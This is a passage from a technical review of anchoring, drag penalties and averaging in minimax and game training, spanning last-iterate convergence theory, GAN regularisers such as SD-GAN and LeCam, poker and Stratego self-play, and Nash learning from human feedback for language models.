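where σₖ is the current reference, counting the initial one as the first, and σ₁ is the starting strategy. After nine references, for example, the anchor is 90% the latest reference and 10% the starting point. The anchor therefore moves more gradually.

These are the guaranteed rates for the duality gap of the last iterate after T steps, up to logarithms. (For games that aren't bilinear, they use a closely related measure based on gradients.)

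| Anchor | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest reference only | T^(-1/2) | T^(-1/10) |
| Latest reference blended with the start | 1/T | T^(-1/7) |

While the reference is fixed, the penalty makes the game strongly monotone, so the players approach the game's temporary solution exponentially fast with exact gradients, or at a rate of about 1/t in squared distance with noisy ones. The second part of the proof uses a potential function that barely increases from one reference to the next to show that, after K references, the distance between a reference and the next temporary solution is of order 1/K. Without the blending, the distance was of order 1/√K. With exact gradients, each reference needs only about log T steps, so K is nearly T. With noise, each needs about T^(6/7) steps, so K is only about T^(1/7).

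With noisy gradients, halving the guaranteed gap takes 128 times as many steps, down from 1,024 times before. Averaging the strategies over time needs only about 4 times as many, since its gap shrinks like 1/√T. On these bounds, getting the last iterate to converge therefore needs many more steps than averaging, but it's worthwhile when strategies are neural networks, which are hard to average.

In experiments on 50-by-50 games with random payoffs, the blended anchor did only slightly better than the unblended one when gradients were noisy, and about as well as the other methods when gradients were exact. Its advantage was large on a harder convex-concave problem with noise.

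### Perturbing one player

Training with a fixed reference can still give an exact equilibrium strategy. Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization*, penalise only the player whose equilibrium strategy they want to find. They prove that if the penalty is weak enough, that player's strategy in the penalised game is exactly an equilibrium strategy of the original game.

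The game xy shows why. Let both variables lie between −1 and 1, and pull only x toward a fixed reference of 1. Since y always plays its best response, x faces the loss |x| + (λ/2)(x − 1)². Just to the right of zero, |x| has slope 1, while the penalty pushes x to the right with a force of about λ. If λ is at most 1, x therefore stays at exactly 0, its equilibrium value in the original game. If λ is 2, x settles at 0.5. If both players are pulled toward the reference point (1, 0) with λ = 0.5, the solution is (0.2, 0.4), so x moves away from 0 even though the penalty is weak.

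When only one player is penalised, the game is bilinear and the strategies form a polytope (a region with flat sides, such as the set of probabilities over a list of moves), the penalised player's worst-case loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from the equilibrium set. A weak penalty has a small slope everywhere, so a weak enough one doesn't move the solution off that set. In a lopsided rock-paper-scissors game whose equilibrium is 20%, 60% and 20%, penalising one player gave exactly the equilibrium for every penalty strength λ below 2.5, whereas penalising both players shifted the solution for every positive λ.

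Alternating gradient steps on the one-sided game converge exponentially fast in the last iterate. The safe range for λ depends on the game and is usually unknown, so Abe and colleagues also give a version that starts with any λ, approximately solves the resulting game, and halves λ if the duality gap in the original game is too large. The number of halvings is bounded regardless of the target accuracy, so convergence remains exponentially fast.

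The result has three limits. The safe λ can be arbitrarily small in some games, which makes the constant in the rate arbitrarily large. Each run gives only one player's strategy, so finding the other's takes a second run with the roles reversed. The result also depends on corners in the worst-case loss, which are specific to bilinear games on polytopes. If the worst-case loss is smooth at its minimum, as it would be if the game were strongly concave in y, even a weak fixed pull moves the solution.

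### Doing without a reference

Every method with a moving reference needs a drag strength and a schedule for updating the reference. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, argue that tuning these is hard when the payoffs are unknown, and unsafe when the payoffs change during learning, because the reference may be based on old payoffs. They use the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, an old model from evolutionary game theory. A move whose payoff is above the player's current average gains probability in proportion to the excess, and all the probabilities are then scaled down slightly so that they still sum to one.

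This method converges in zero-sum games without any penalty. In the discrete version, the sum of a player's squared excesses falls like t^(-2/3), so the excesses fall like t^(-1/3). In a rock-paper-scissors game with drifting payoffs, the method stayed closer to equilibrium than a reference-based rule, which oscillated widely.

The guarantee is weaker when payoffs are noisy. The rule ignores payoffs below the average, so noise that makes a move look better adds probability to it, while noise that makes it look worse may have no effect. This leaves a bias that smaller steps don't remove, and the theorem guarantees only that the excesses end up below a level that depends on the noise. With three moves and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the bound allows an excess of up to 0.59 in a game whose payoffs are between −1 and 1. The true error is probably far smaller, but unlike the bounds for Abe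 and colleagues' methods, this one doesn't go to zero under noise.

### Anchoring to the starting point

Another line of work fixes the anchor permanently at the starting point and lets the pull fade. The idea comes from Benjamin Halpern, who used it in 1967 to find fixed points of functions. Yoon and Ryu (2021), in *Accelerated Algorithms for Smooth Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, combine it with extragradient:

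trial point = sₜ + (s₀ − sₜ)/(t + 2) + η·v(sₜ),
sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + (s₀ − sₜ)/(t + 2) + η·v(trial point),

where v is the update direction of plain GDA. For every smooth convex-concave objective, the squared size of the gradient at the last iterate is at most 260·ℓ²D²/(t + 1)² when η = 1/(8ℓ), where D is the starting distance from an equilibrium. A varying step size reduces the constant to 27.

Extragradient's last iterate achieves only 1/t on this measure. The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the pull weakens over time, so the rule changes from step to step. Yoon and Ryu also prove that no method using only gradients can beat 1/t² by more than a constant factor. In their proof of the 1/t² rate, they track a weighted sum of the squared gradient and the inner product of the gradient with s − s₀, with weights that grow like t² and t respectively. This sum never increases,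 so the squared gradient has to fall like 1/t².

Why would pulling toward an arbitrary starting point help? In continuous time, a pull of strength 1/t on the game xy gives

s′ = i·s − (s − s₀)/t, or equivalently (t·s)′ = i·(t·s) + s₀.

The solution is s = s₀·(e^(it) − 1)/(it), which is exactly the uniform average of the undamped orbit. The same algebra works for any linear game, so the fading pull makes the players themselves follow the path that passive averaging would have computed separately.

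On xy with noisy gradients, the anchor's pull toward the start fades until it is weaker than extragradient's own small inward pull. The last iterate then wanders at a distance of about σ from the solution, as it does without the anchor. Yoon and Ryu's guarantee assumes exact gradients.

*Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) extends the approach to some games that aren't convex-concave. It measures progress by the gradient, which is still meaningful in such games, while the duality gap generally isn't. *Moving Anchor Extragradient Methods For Smooth Structured Minimax Problems* (2023) lets the anchor move during the run, which makes the method more like a drag toward past iterates.

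### Does any of this cover the 2016 rule?

None of these theorems covers historical averaging as Salimans and colleagues defined it in 2016. Their rule pulls both players toward uniform averages with a fixed strength of λ = 2, in games that are neither convex nor concave. The uniform average is the hardest part to reconcile with the theorems, in which the anchor either keeps moving at a constant rate, jumps to the current strategy at intervals, or stays still while the pull fades. In historical averaging, the pull stays constant while the anchor slows down.

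Part of the smoothed GDA argument still seems to hold after the change. Each step lowers K − 2d + 2P by an amount proportional to κ. Over T steps, the total decrease is proportional to T if κ is constant, but only to log T if κ = 1/t. For a maximum of finitely many functions, the guaranteed gradient size would therefore be of order 1/√(log T), and halving that bound would require raising the number of steps to the fourth power. This is a sketch, not a published theorem, and it would apply only when the penalty is on x alone and λ is above 3ℓ. At λ = 2, the smoothness constant ℓ would have to be below 2/3, and there is no reason to expect that of a neural network.

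For the rule itself, what remains is the earlier calculation on xy. In the table, c is the condition number that each paper uses.

| Method | Anchor | Games covered | Guarantee | Covers the 2016 rule? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothed GDA (Zhang and colleagues) | Exponential average of x | Nonconvex in x, concave in y | 1/ε⁴ steps; 1/ε² for a maximum of finitely many functions | No: constant κ, one player, λ > 3ℓ |
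| Smoothed GDA (Yang and colleagues) | Exponential average of x | Nonconvex in x, Polyak-Łojasiewicz in y | c/ε² steps; c²/ε⁴ with noise | No: constant κ, one player |
| Smoothed GDA with running gradient estimates (Jiang and colleagues) | Exponential average of x | Nonconvex in x, concave in y, finite dataset | 1/ε⁴ steps | No: constant κ, one player |
| Dissipative GDA (Zheng and colleagues) | Exponential averages of both players | Bilinear; strongly convex-concave | Exponential | No: constant κ, exact gradients |
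| Changed payoffs (Perolat and colleagues) | Reference replaced by each solution | Monotone | Exact equilibrium, no rate | No: the anchor isn't an average |
| Blended reference (Abe and colleagues) | Latest reference mixed with the start | Smooth monotone | 1/T; T^(-1/7) with noise | No: the anchor isn't an average |
| One-sided penalty (Abe and colleagues) | Fixed, one player | Bilinear on polytopes | Exponential, exact for weak λ | No: the anchor never moves |
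| Anchored extragradient (Yoon and Ryu) | Starting point, with a fading pull | Smooth convex-concave | Squared gradient of order 1/t² | No: the anchor never moves |
| Historical averaging (2016) | Uniform averages of both players | xy, by direct calculation | t^(-1/(1 + λ²)) | Yes, on xy only |

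## Does the drag term help real networks?

Since no theorem covers historical averaging on neural networks, the case for it depends on experiments, and there are few of them. Salimans and colleagues ran a single comparison on images. Their main recipe for CIFAR-10 left historical averaging out. It combined class labels, minibatch features (which let the discriminator look at several images together), a modified batch normalisation and softened targets for the discriminator. They then removed one ingredient at a time and measured the Inception Score:

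| Model | Inception Score |
| --- | --- |
| Real images | 11.24 |
| Full recipe | 8.09 |
| Labels removed, historical averaging added | 6.86 |
| Labels removed | 4.36 |
| Minibatch features removed | 3.87 |

Historical averaging recovered 2.50 of the 3.73 points lost by removing the labels, or about two thirds. It didn't fix the model without minibatch features, though the paper gives no score for that attempt. This makes sense because, without minibatch features, the discriminator judges each image separately and pushes a collapsed generator's identical outputs in the same direction, so they never separate. A drag term can slow their movement, but it doesn't reward the generator for variety.

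The ablation doesn't test adding historical averaging to the full recipe, so it can't show whether the penalty helps a GAN that already trains well. The baseline is also weak. In the paper's published NeurIPS 2016 reviews, one reviewer remarked that a reasonably well-trained standard GAN should beat the model without labels. Later results support this, since the plain DCGANs that Ge and colleagues used as baselines scored 6.16 and 6.72 without labels. These networks differ from the 2016 one, but historical averaging seems to have brought a broken run up to about the level of an ordinary GAN.

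The same reviewer pointed out that none of the experiments measured stability, which was the stated aim of the techniques. Each model also has only one score. The table's standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.12 are far below the run-to-run spread of about 0.3 that Feng and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, so they probably don't include differences between training runs.

### A pull on the discriminator's weights

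A better test of the penalty came two years later, on a toy dataset. In *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that GANs oscillate partly because the discriminator forgets. It trains only on the current generator's fakes, so it stops recognising older ones, and the generator can return to them. To show this, they saved sets of fake digits at intervals during a GAN's training and trained a new discriminator on each set in turn. Its accuracy on each set dropped sharply after it trained on the next.

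Their remedy is based on elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method for training one network on a series of tasks. EWC pulls each weight toward its past values, with a strength proportional to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which roughly measures how much the weight mattered for recognising past fakes. If the pull is equally strong for every weight, the penalty becomes historical averaging with an exponential anchor, and Liang and colleagues ran that version as a comparison. They list a coefficient of 0.01, but it multiplies a sum of past weightings that settles at 200, so the drag strength λ is 2, the same as in the 2016 rule. The anchor has a memory of 200 steps.

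They trained each model ten times on eight clusters arranged in a ring. The table gives means and standard deviations after 25,000 steps:

| Penalty on the discriminator | Inception Score (real data: 7.87) | Divergence from the real data (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.84 ± 2.33 | 19.6 ± 3.1 |
| Pull toward zero | 5.97 ± 1.67 | 15.2 ± 2.7 |
| Pull toward the past average, all weights equal | 7.31 ± 0.16 | 13.3 ± 0.9 |
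| Pull toward the past average, weighted by importance (EWC) | 7.67 ± 0.11 | 11.9 ± 0.8 |

This is the best direct evidence that historical averaging helps neural networks. The ordinary GAN's generator kept moving from cluster to cluster, and adding the drag term made the results better and far more consistent. The comparison with a pull toward zero is less informative than it looks, because that pull was 200 times weaker.

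Liang and colleagues didn't test the equal-weight version on images. With EWC, the best FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.44 to 34.84 for a DCGAN, from 30.23 to 29.67 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, and from 27.21 to 25.51 for a DCGAN with spectral normalisation (which limits how steep the discriminator can be). The gain was much smaller where the discriminator already had other regularisation.

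### Self-Distilling GANs

Nowinowski and Krawiec turn the EMA generator, which normally stays outside training, into an anchor. At each generator update, their method, SD-GAN, does the following:

1. It gives the same random noise to the live generator and to the EMA generator.
2. It measures how different the two images look, using LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations the images produce in a pretrained vision network.
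3. It adds this distance, multiplied by a weight α, to the live generator's loss. The gradient changes only the live generator, and the EMA copy follows by averaging as usual.

The discriminator has no drag term. To show that a drag on the generator alone is enough, Nowinowski and Krawiec analyse the Dirac-GAN, which is the game xy near its equilibrium. If x is the generator and m is its moving average, the equations are

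x′ = −y − λ(x − m), y′ = x, m′ = κ(x − m).

Solutions proportional to e^(μt) exist when

μ³ + (λ + κ)·μ² + μ + κ = 0.

By the Routh-Hurwitz test, the roots of a cubic μ³ + aμ² + bμ + c all have negative real parts exactly when a, b and c are positive and ab > c. Here the condition ab > c becomes λ + κ > κ, so the players converge to the equilibrium for any positive drag strength λ, even if their learning rates differ.

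With λ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the roots are −0.11 and −0.49 ± 0.80i. The slow mode decayed at a rate of 0.047 when both players had a drag term at these settings, so dropping the discriminator's drag makes it decay more than twice as fast. However, the original cycle decays about half as fast.

In the Dirac-GAN, the generator's output is its one weight, so comparing outputs is the same as comparing weights. The proof therefore supports a weight penalty as much as it supports SD-GAN, and it doesn't show why one would work better than the other.

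On real networks, these are the FID scores:

| Dataset | Model | Passive EMA only | With self-distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFHQ faces | StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| FFHQ faces | ProjectedGAN | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| FFHQ faces | StyleNAT | 2.17 | 2.27 |
| LSUN Church | StyleGAN2-ADA | 4.60 | 4.16 |
| LSUN Church | ProjectedGAN | 2.11 | 1.91 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | StyleGAN-XL | 2.24 | 2.02 |

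Both columns are scores for the EMA generator, so the difference between them is what the feedback adds to passive averaging. The feedback helped in five of six cases. But some baselines are weaker than the published ones. The original ProjectedGAN paper reported 1.59 on LSUN Church, better than the self-distilled version here. Nowinowski and Krawiec couldn't reproduce that figure, even with the official trained weights.

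FID and LPIPS both rely on networks trained on ImageNet, so the penalty might improve FID without improving the images, but most of the gain seems real. Replacing LPIPS with a plain pixel-by-pixel distance gave an FID of 3.46 for StyleGAN2-ADA and 3.35 for ProjectedGAN on FFHQ, and a distance based on the discriminator's features gave 3.52 for StyleGAN2-ADA. A version of FID that uses an untrained network also improved in most cases, such as from 79.3 to 14.1 for ProjectedGAN on FFHQ, though it got worse for StyleGAN-XL.

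The self-distilled version of StyleNAT, the only transformer tested on FFHQ, led the baseline until the learning rate began to decay, then fell behind. If the drag helped mainly by damping rotation, its advantage should have survived the decay, because smaller steps reduce noise but not rotation. This is only one model, though, and the drag may also have kept the generator from improving late in training.

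### Drag strength, memory and cost

Nowinowski and Krawiec varied the weight α and the memory of the moving average for ProjectedGAN on FFHQ. The memory is the half-life of an old iterate, counted in training images:

| Weight α | 10,000 images | 20,000 images | 40,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 3.44 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 3.21 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 3.03 | 2.74 |

Every setting beat the baseline's FID of 3.90, and the best one is in the corner of the grid, so stronger drag or longer memory might do better. The half-life also changes the averaged generator that produces the final images, and the baseline used a half-life of only 20,000, so part of the gain from 40,000 may come from better passive averaging. The middle column avoids this problem, and there the FID fell steadily as the drag got stronger. The gaps are larger than the one known difference between repeated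 runs, 3.15 against 3.21 at the default setting.

SD-GAN takes 59% more time per image than StyleGAN2-ADA and 51% more than ProjectedGAN because it also runs a second generator and the LPIPS network. With the pixel distance, the increases are 12% and 18%. Compared with ProjectedGAN, SD-GAN still takes less time overall, since it matched the baseline's best FID with about 32% as many training images on FFHQ and 39% on LSUN Church, or roughly half and three fifths of the baseline's computing time.

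### Comparing images or comparing weights

An appendix to the SD-GAN paper tests a penalty on the generator's weights instead of its images. The method stores ten old copies of the generator, adding a new one every 2,000 images, and pulls the current weights toward the oldest copy. On FFHQ, ProjectedGAN's FID was 3.90 without the penalty, and SD-GAN's was 3.15. With penalty coefficients of 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, ProjectedGAN's FID was 4.20, 3.96, 3.96, 3.85, 4.24 and 4.70, respectively. Only the coefficient of 1,000 improved on the baseline, and by no more than the difference between repeated runs.

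This isn't quite a test of the 2016 rule, because the anchor is a single old checkpoint instead of an average, and the discriminator has no penalty. In theory, the checkpoint should still damp a cycle. If x in the game xy is pulled with a weak strength λ toward its position τ units of time ago, the cycle shrinks at a rate of λ(1 − cos τ)/2. The rate is highest when the delay is half a cycle and zero when it is a whole cycle. The delay here was fixed at about 310 steps, and nobody knows how long a cycle of ProjectedGAN takes, if it has one.

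The appendix changes both the anchor and the distance, so it can't establish which of them matters. There is a good reason to suspect the distance. For small differences, the squared pixel distance between the two generators' images is approximately

|J·(θ − m)|²,

where θ is the live weights, m is the averaged weights, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the weights. So a penalty on images is a penalty on weights that resists changes that alter the images and ignores changes that don't. A plain weight penalty resists both equally. It is therefore either too weak on the weights that matter or so strong on the others that it stops the network from learning.

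EWC also pulls harder on the more important weights, and in the eight-cluster experiment it beat a penalty that pulls equally on all weights. Those two results come from different players in different GANs, but they suggest that the 2016 penalty's main weakness on large networks is how it measures distance.

### Anchoring the discriminator's scores

LeCam regularisation, which Tseng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data*, introduced, keeps moving averages of the discriminator's scores. One average, a_R, follows the scores of real images and the other, a_F, follows the scores of generated images, both with a decay of 0.99. The discriminator's loss then includes w times

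(mean of |D(real) − a_F|²) + (mean of |D(generated) − a_R|²).

The penalty pulls the scores of real images toward the past scores of fakes, and the scores of fakes toward the past scores of real images, which counteracts the discriminator's separation of the two. This helps when training data is scarce, because a discriminator that memorises the training images gives them ever higher scores and stops providing a useful signal to the generator.

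Tseng and colleagues prove what the penalty does to a Wasserstein GAN in a simplified case with one anchor that has settled at a value a. Against the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises

(1/(2w) − a) × (LeCam divergence between real and generated data),

where the LeCam divergence is a measure of difference that always lies between 0 and 2. The factor in front must be positive, so w has to be below 1/(2a). In their experiments, weights above 0.5 made the FID worse.

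The gains are large when data are scarce. For BigGAN on CIFAR-10, the FID fell from 9.74 to 8.31 with the full dataset and from 48.08 to 35.23 with a tenth of it. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) still uses the method in all of its GAN experiments.

The penalty worked better with moving averages as anchors than with constants. With 20% of CIFAR-10, BigGAN scored 21.86 without the penalty and 15.27 with it. When Tseng and colleagues replaced the averages with constants, anchors fixed at ±1 gave 19.81, and anchors fixed at ±0.5 gave 30.64, which is worse than no penalty. The averages eventually settle close to ±0.5, so fixing anchors near their final values from the start can do harm.

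But LeCam regularisation has little to do with damping cycles. In the Dirac-GAN, the real data are at 0, where the discriminator's score is always 0, so a_R is always 0 and a_F has no effect on the gradients. The averages therefore contribute nothing to the damping, which comes only from the remaining penalty of w·(ψθ)² on the size of the fake score. This penalty leaves the eigenvalues at the equilibrium unchanged and shrinks the orbit slowly, with 1/r² growing at a rate of about w/2, where r is the distance from the equilibrium. Starting from r = 1 with w = 0.3, the players are still 0.08 from the equilibrium after a time of 1,000.

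### Friction without an average

In *Controlled-Minimax*, Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026) apply control theory to the same problem. They differentiate the GDA equations with respect to time to get the players' accelerations, then add friction of −λ times the velocity. A second term, with weight b, couples each player to the other's velocity. They prove that the velocity decays exponentially if λ is more than twice a bound on the game's second derivatives.

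The players can stop moving without being at an equilibrium. Integrated over time, friction on velocity becomes −λ(s − s₀), where s₀ is the starting point, so without the coupling term the controlled system is gradient descent-ascent (GDA) with a fixed anchor at s₀. On the game xy, the theorem requires λ > 2, and the players then come to rest at least 89% as far from the equilibrium as they started.

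The algorithm they run replaces velocities with current gradients, so the friction only multiplies the learning rate by 1 − λ. The effect of the coupling depends on the sign of the game. With the update as printed and b positive, one step on xy multiplies the state by 1 + ηb + iη(1 − λ), which pushes the players outward faster than plain GDA. On −xy, the same rule pulls them inward.

Luo and colleagues tested nine settings on StyleGAN2-ADA and compared the FID after seven days of training. The best setting improved it from 3.37 to 2.91 on CIFAR-10, from 10.48 to 8.18 on LSUN Cat and from 7.81 to 5.46 on FFHQ. These gains are hard to attribute to the method. With λ = 0.001 and b = 0.0001, the learning rate changes by 0.1% and the coupling is tiny unless one player's gradients are vastly larger than the other's, yet the FID on FFHQ still fell to 6.06. Variation between runs is a more likely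 cause. The spreads in the results table are each run's fluctuations over the last day, so they don't measure how much separate runs differ.

### Which results are evidence of damping?

A drag term can improve a GAN without damping any cycle, by slowing the discriminator, limiting overfitting or steadying the generator against gradient noise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge the first possibility, describing EWC as a way of slowing the discriminator parameter by parameter.

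Their eight-cluster experiment comes closest to isolating damping, because the ordinary GAN visibly cycles on that dataset and the drag was the only change. SD-GAN has the best-controlled image experiments, since its baseline already includes passive averaging. Nowinowski and Krawiec also measured how much the image from a fixed noise input changed between checkpoints. For StyleGAN2-ADA on FFHQ, the average change fell from 0.375 to 0.295. This is only indirect evidence of damping, because the penalty explicitly discourages such changes, and a generator that learned more slowly would also change less between checkpoints.

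The missing experiment is to compute the eigenvalues of the training dynamics with and without the drag, as Berard and colleagues did for ordinary GANs. If the drag damps rotation, the eigenvalues with large imaginary parts should move toward the side of the complex plane where the dynamics are attracting.

### Why passive averaging became the standard

Historical averaging leaves the game's stationary points unchanged, so Yazıcı and colleagues' concern that a penalty can change the game's solution doesn't apply to it. Their practical argument for passive averaging is stronger. Because the average doesn't affect training, researchers can keep several averages with different values of β in a single run and choose the best at the end, whereas each drag strength needs its own run. A poor drag strength also damages the model, as the FID of 4.70 in the weight-penalty test shows, while researchers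 can discard a poor average.

Gradient penalties and spectral normalisation soon became common alternatives to the 2016 penalty, and they steady the discriminator without any record of past parameters. The evidence for the 2016 penalty was a toy game and one repaired CIFAR-10 run. SD-GAN is better evidence for letting the average influence training, but it is new, and with LPIPS it increases the training time of the convolutional models by half or more, while a passive average adds almost no time.

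## How are these remedies used in self-play and language-model training?

In self-play, an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Training is then a two-player game even if both sides share one network, and it can circle an equilibrium as GAN training can. The theory of averaging fits these games better than it fits GANs, because they are zero-sum and the payoff is linear in each player's mixture of strategies. But the guarantee covers the average of past strategies, which is harder to store in a network than an average of its weights.

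### Why poker solvers output the average strategy

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so predictable play gives information away and good play has to be random. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, became the standard method for solving such games. It keeps a table with one row for every information state, meaning everything a player knows at a decision (in poker, their own cards and the betting so far). Each row records each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the strategy played there. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive regret.

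Low regret in every row implies low regret in the whole game, so by the regret argument the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√t. The current strategies may keep cycling, which is why CFR outputs the average.

The average strategy has to behave like a player who picks one past strategy at random before each hand and sticks with it. *On the Power of Perturbation under Sampling in Solving Extensive-Form Games* gives the formula, which weights each past strategy's row by the probability that the player's own choices under that strategy would lead to the row's decision. Suppose one past strategy always reaches a certain decision and then bets, while another reaches it one time in ten and then folds. An even mixture of these strategies bets at that decision with probability 1/1.1, or 91%, whereas a plain mean of the rows would give 50%.

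A table works only if it fits in storage. Compressed tables have handled games with up to 10¹⁴ information states, but larger games need neural networks. Computing an exact average then requires keeping every past network, because averaging the networks' weights doesn't generally average their strategies.

### A second network that imitates the average

Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, got around this with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each agent has two networks:

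- The first learns by trial and error which moves earn the most against the other player's past play. It approximates a best response.
- The second trains on a record of the moves that the first network chose, and learns to predict them. It approximates the agent's average strategy.

The agent plays its average strategy 90% of the time and its best response the other 10%, because otherwise the second network would have no new moves to imitate. The full record is too long to keep, so the agent stores a random sample in which every past move is equally likely to be included. This preserves the uniform weighting of fictitious play. When Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent moves, training diverged.

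In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Exploitability is what a worst-case opponent would win on average, or half the duality gap. Heinrich and Silver also trained a second network to record the average strategy of DQN, an ordinary learning algorithm, without letting that average affect play. This passive averaging didn't approach an equilibrium. Averaging only helps if the players have low regret, which DQN doesn't guarantee. Heinrich and Silver's own explanation is that DQN's games cover a narrow range of situations, whereas NFSP gets steadier data because it mostly plays its slowly changing average.

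In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, NFSP lost narrowly to the three best programs from a 2014 competition. Its losses were 13.6, 17.4 and 52.1 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

### Training against a population of past opponents

The alternative is to keep the old agents and use them as opponents. In each round of the double oracle method, the algorithm solves the small game among the stored policies, trains a best response to the resulting equilibrium mixture, and adds that response to the collection. Double oracle recomputes the weights on past policies every round, whereas fictitious play weights them all equally. Pipeline PSRO, a method in this family, beat the handcrafted programs for Barrage Stratego, a smaller version of the board game Stratego, winning up to 81% of its games.

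Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, note that the algorithm usually reaches strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, but they construct games where it is much slower. In one, both players name a number and the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The best response to a collection of numbers is then never more than one above its largest member, so the largest number in the collection rises by at most one per round until it reaches the only equilibrium, where both players name the highest number allowed. The players name their numbers one binary digit at a time, so a game that lasts only 20 moves has about a million numbers. From random starting points, the algorithm takes at least 350,000 rounds on average to reach the equilibrium.

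### DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) used a drag term instead of a population for the full game of Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. The game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit Texas Hold'em, which makes it too large for the search methods that work in poker.

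The DeepNash system trains a convolutional network with the changed payoffs from Perolat's 2020 work, which penalise a player for moving away from a reference strategy. In DeepNash, the reference is a network. After a fixed number of learning steps, the current network becomes the next reference, and the penalty shifts gradually from the old reference to the new one. The penalty never involves more than two old networks, however long training lasts.

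The network also gives every legal move some probability, including blunders, so Perolat and colleagues filter out very unlikely moves late in training and during play.

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon platform and won 42 of them, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the moving reference contributed.

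### Do agents need this machinery?

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithms on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Over 7,000 training runs, none of NFSP, PSRO and DeepNash's algorithm outperformed well-tuned generic policy gradient methods, which simply raise the probability of moves that did well.

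But the generic methods already contain a drag. They include an entropy bonus, which rewards random play and so acts as a pull toward the uniform strategy, and they limit how far each update can move the policy. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, writes out both parts. Its next policy maximises

expected payoff − λ·KL(π, ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π, πₜ),

where ρ is a reference policy (the "magnet") and πₜ is the current one. The comparison is therefore evidence against the more elaborate uses of the past, but not against drag itself. Samuel Sokota, who led the work on magnetic mirror descent, is also an author of the comparison.

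Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, went further with a generic method. Generals.io is a real-time strategy game in which each player sees only the part of the map near their own territory. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs with an entropy bonus, playing only against its current self. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

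The agent they deployed was an EMA of the weights, and it was consistently stronger than the last iterate. This is the same passive averaging used in GAN training, where the weights are averaged as a substitute for averaging the strategy. Straka and colleagues attribute the EMA's advantage partly to its smoothing out abrupt changes from single updates. So a stored league of past opponents isn't necessary for superhuman play in this game, though it might still help in others.

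### Language models with cyclic preferences

Developers commonly fine-tune language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Single scores can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

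Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a population can have such a cycle. Their example has three responses and three equal groups of people. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. The population therefore chooses 2 over 1, 1 over 3 and 3 over 2, as in rock-paper-scissors, except that each response wins by two to one instead of every time.

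When the first group is 30% of people and the other two are 35% each, response 1 gets the highest score, so RLHF produces a model that always gives response 1. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third, the model switches entirely to response 2. Munos and colleagues instead propose a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The target is the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each try to produce the preferred response. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives responses 1 and 2 35% of the time each and response 3 30% of the time, and these probabilities change smoothly as the group sizes change. In general, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

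The last iterate matters more for language models than for poker. Simple self-play on this game can cycle, with only the average of past policies converging, and a developer would then have to deploy a mixture of models. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints take 1.6 TB, and all of them must stay ready for use even though each response uses only one. The reduction by Cai and colleagues doesn't help, since its players have to play the average in every round. Training another model to imitate the mixture, as NFSP does, adds a training stage and imitation errors.

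### Nash-MD and Nash-EMA

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, pulls toward a fixed reference ρ, which is the model as it stood before this stage of training. The opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference. In each step, with P(y) the probability that response y beats the blended opponent, the new policy is

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ηλ)·log πₜ(y) + ηλ·log ρ(y) + η·P(y) + constant.

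The first two terms on the right are the blend, an average of log-probabilities. Munos and colleagues compare this to Polyak-Ruppert averaging, except that here the average affects the training dynamics because the model plays against it.

They prove that the last iterate converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, not of the original one. With shrinking step sizes, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8/(λ²·(T + 1)) after T steps. The bound is loose for weak penalties. At λ = 0.008, the value in their experiments, it is 12.5 after 10,000 steps, which allows the model's probabilities to be off by a typical factor of about 270,000.

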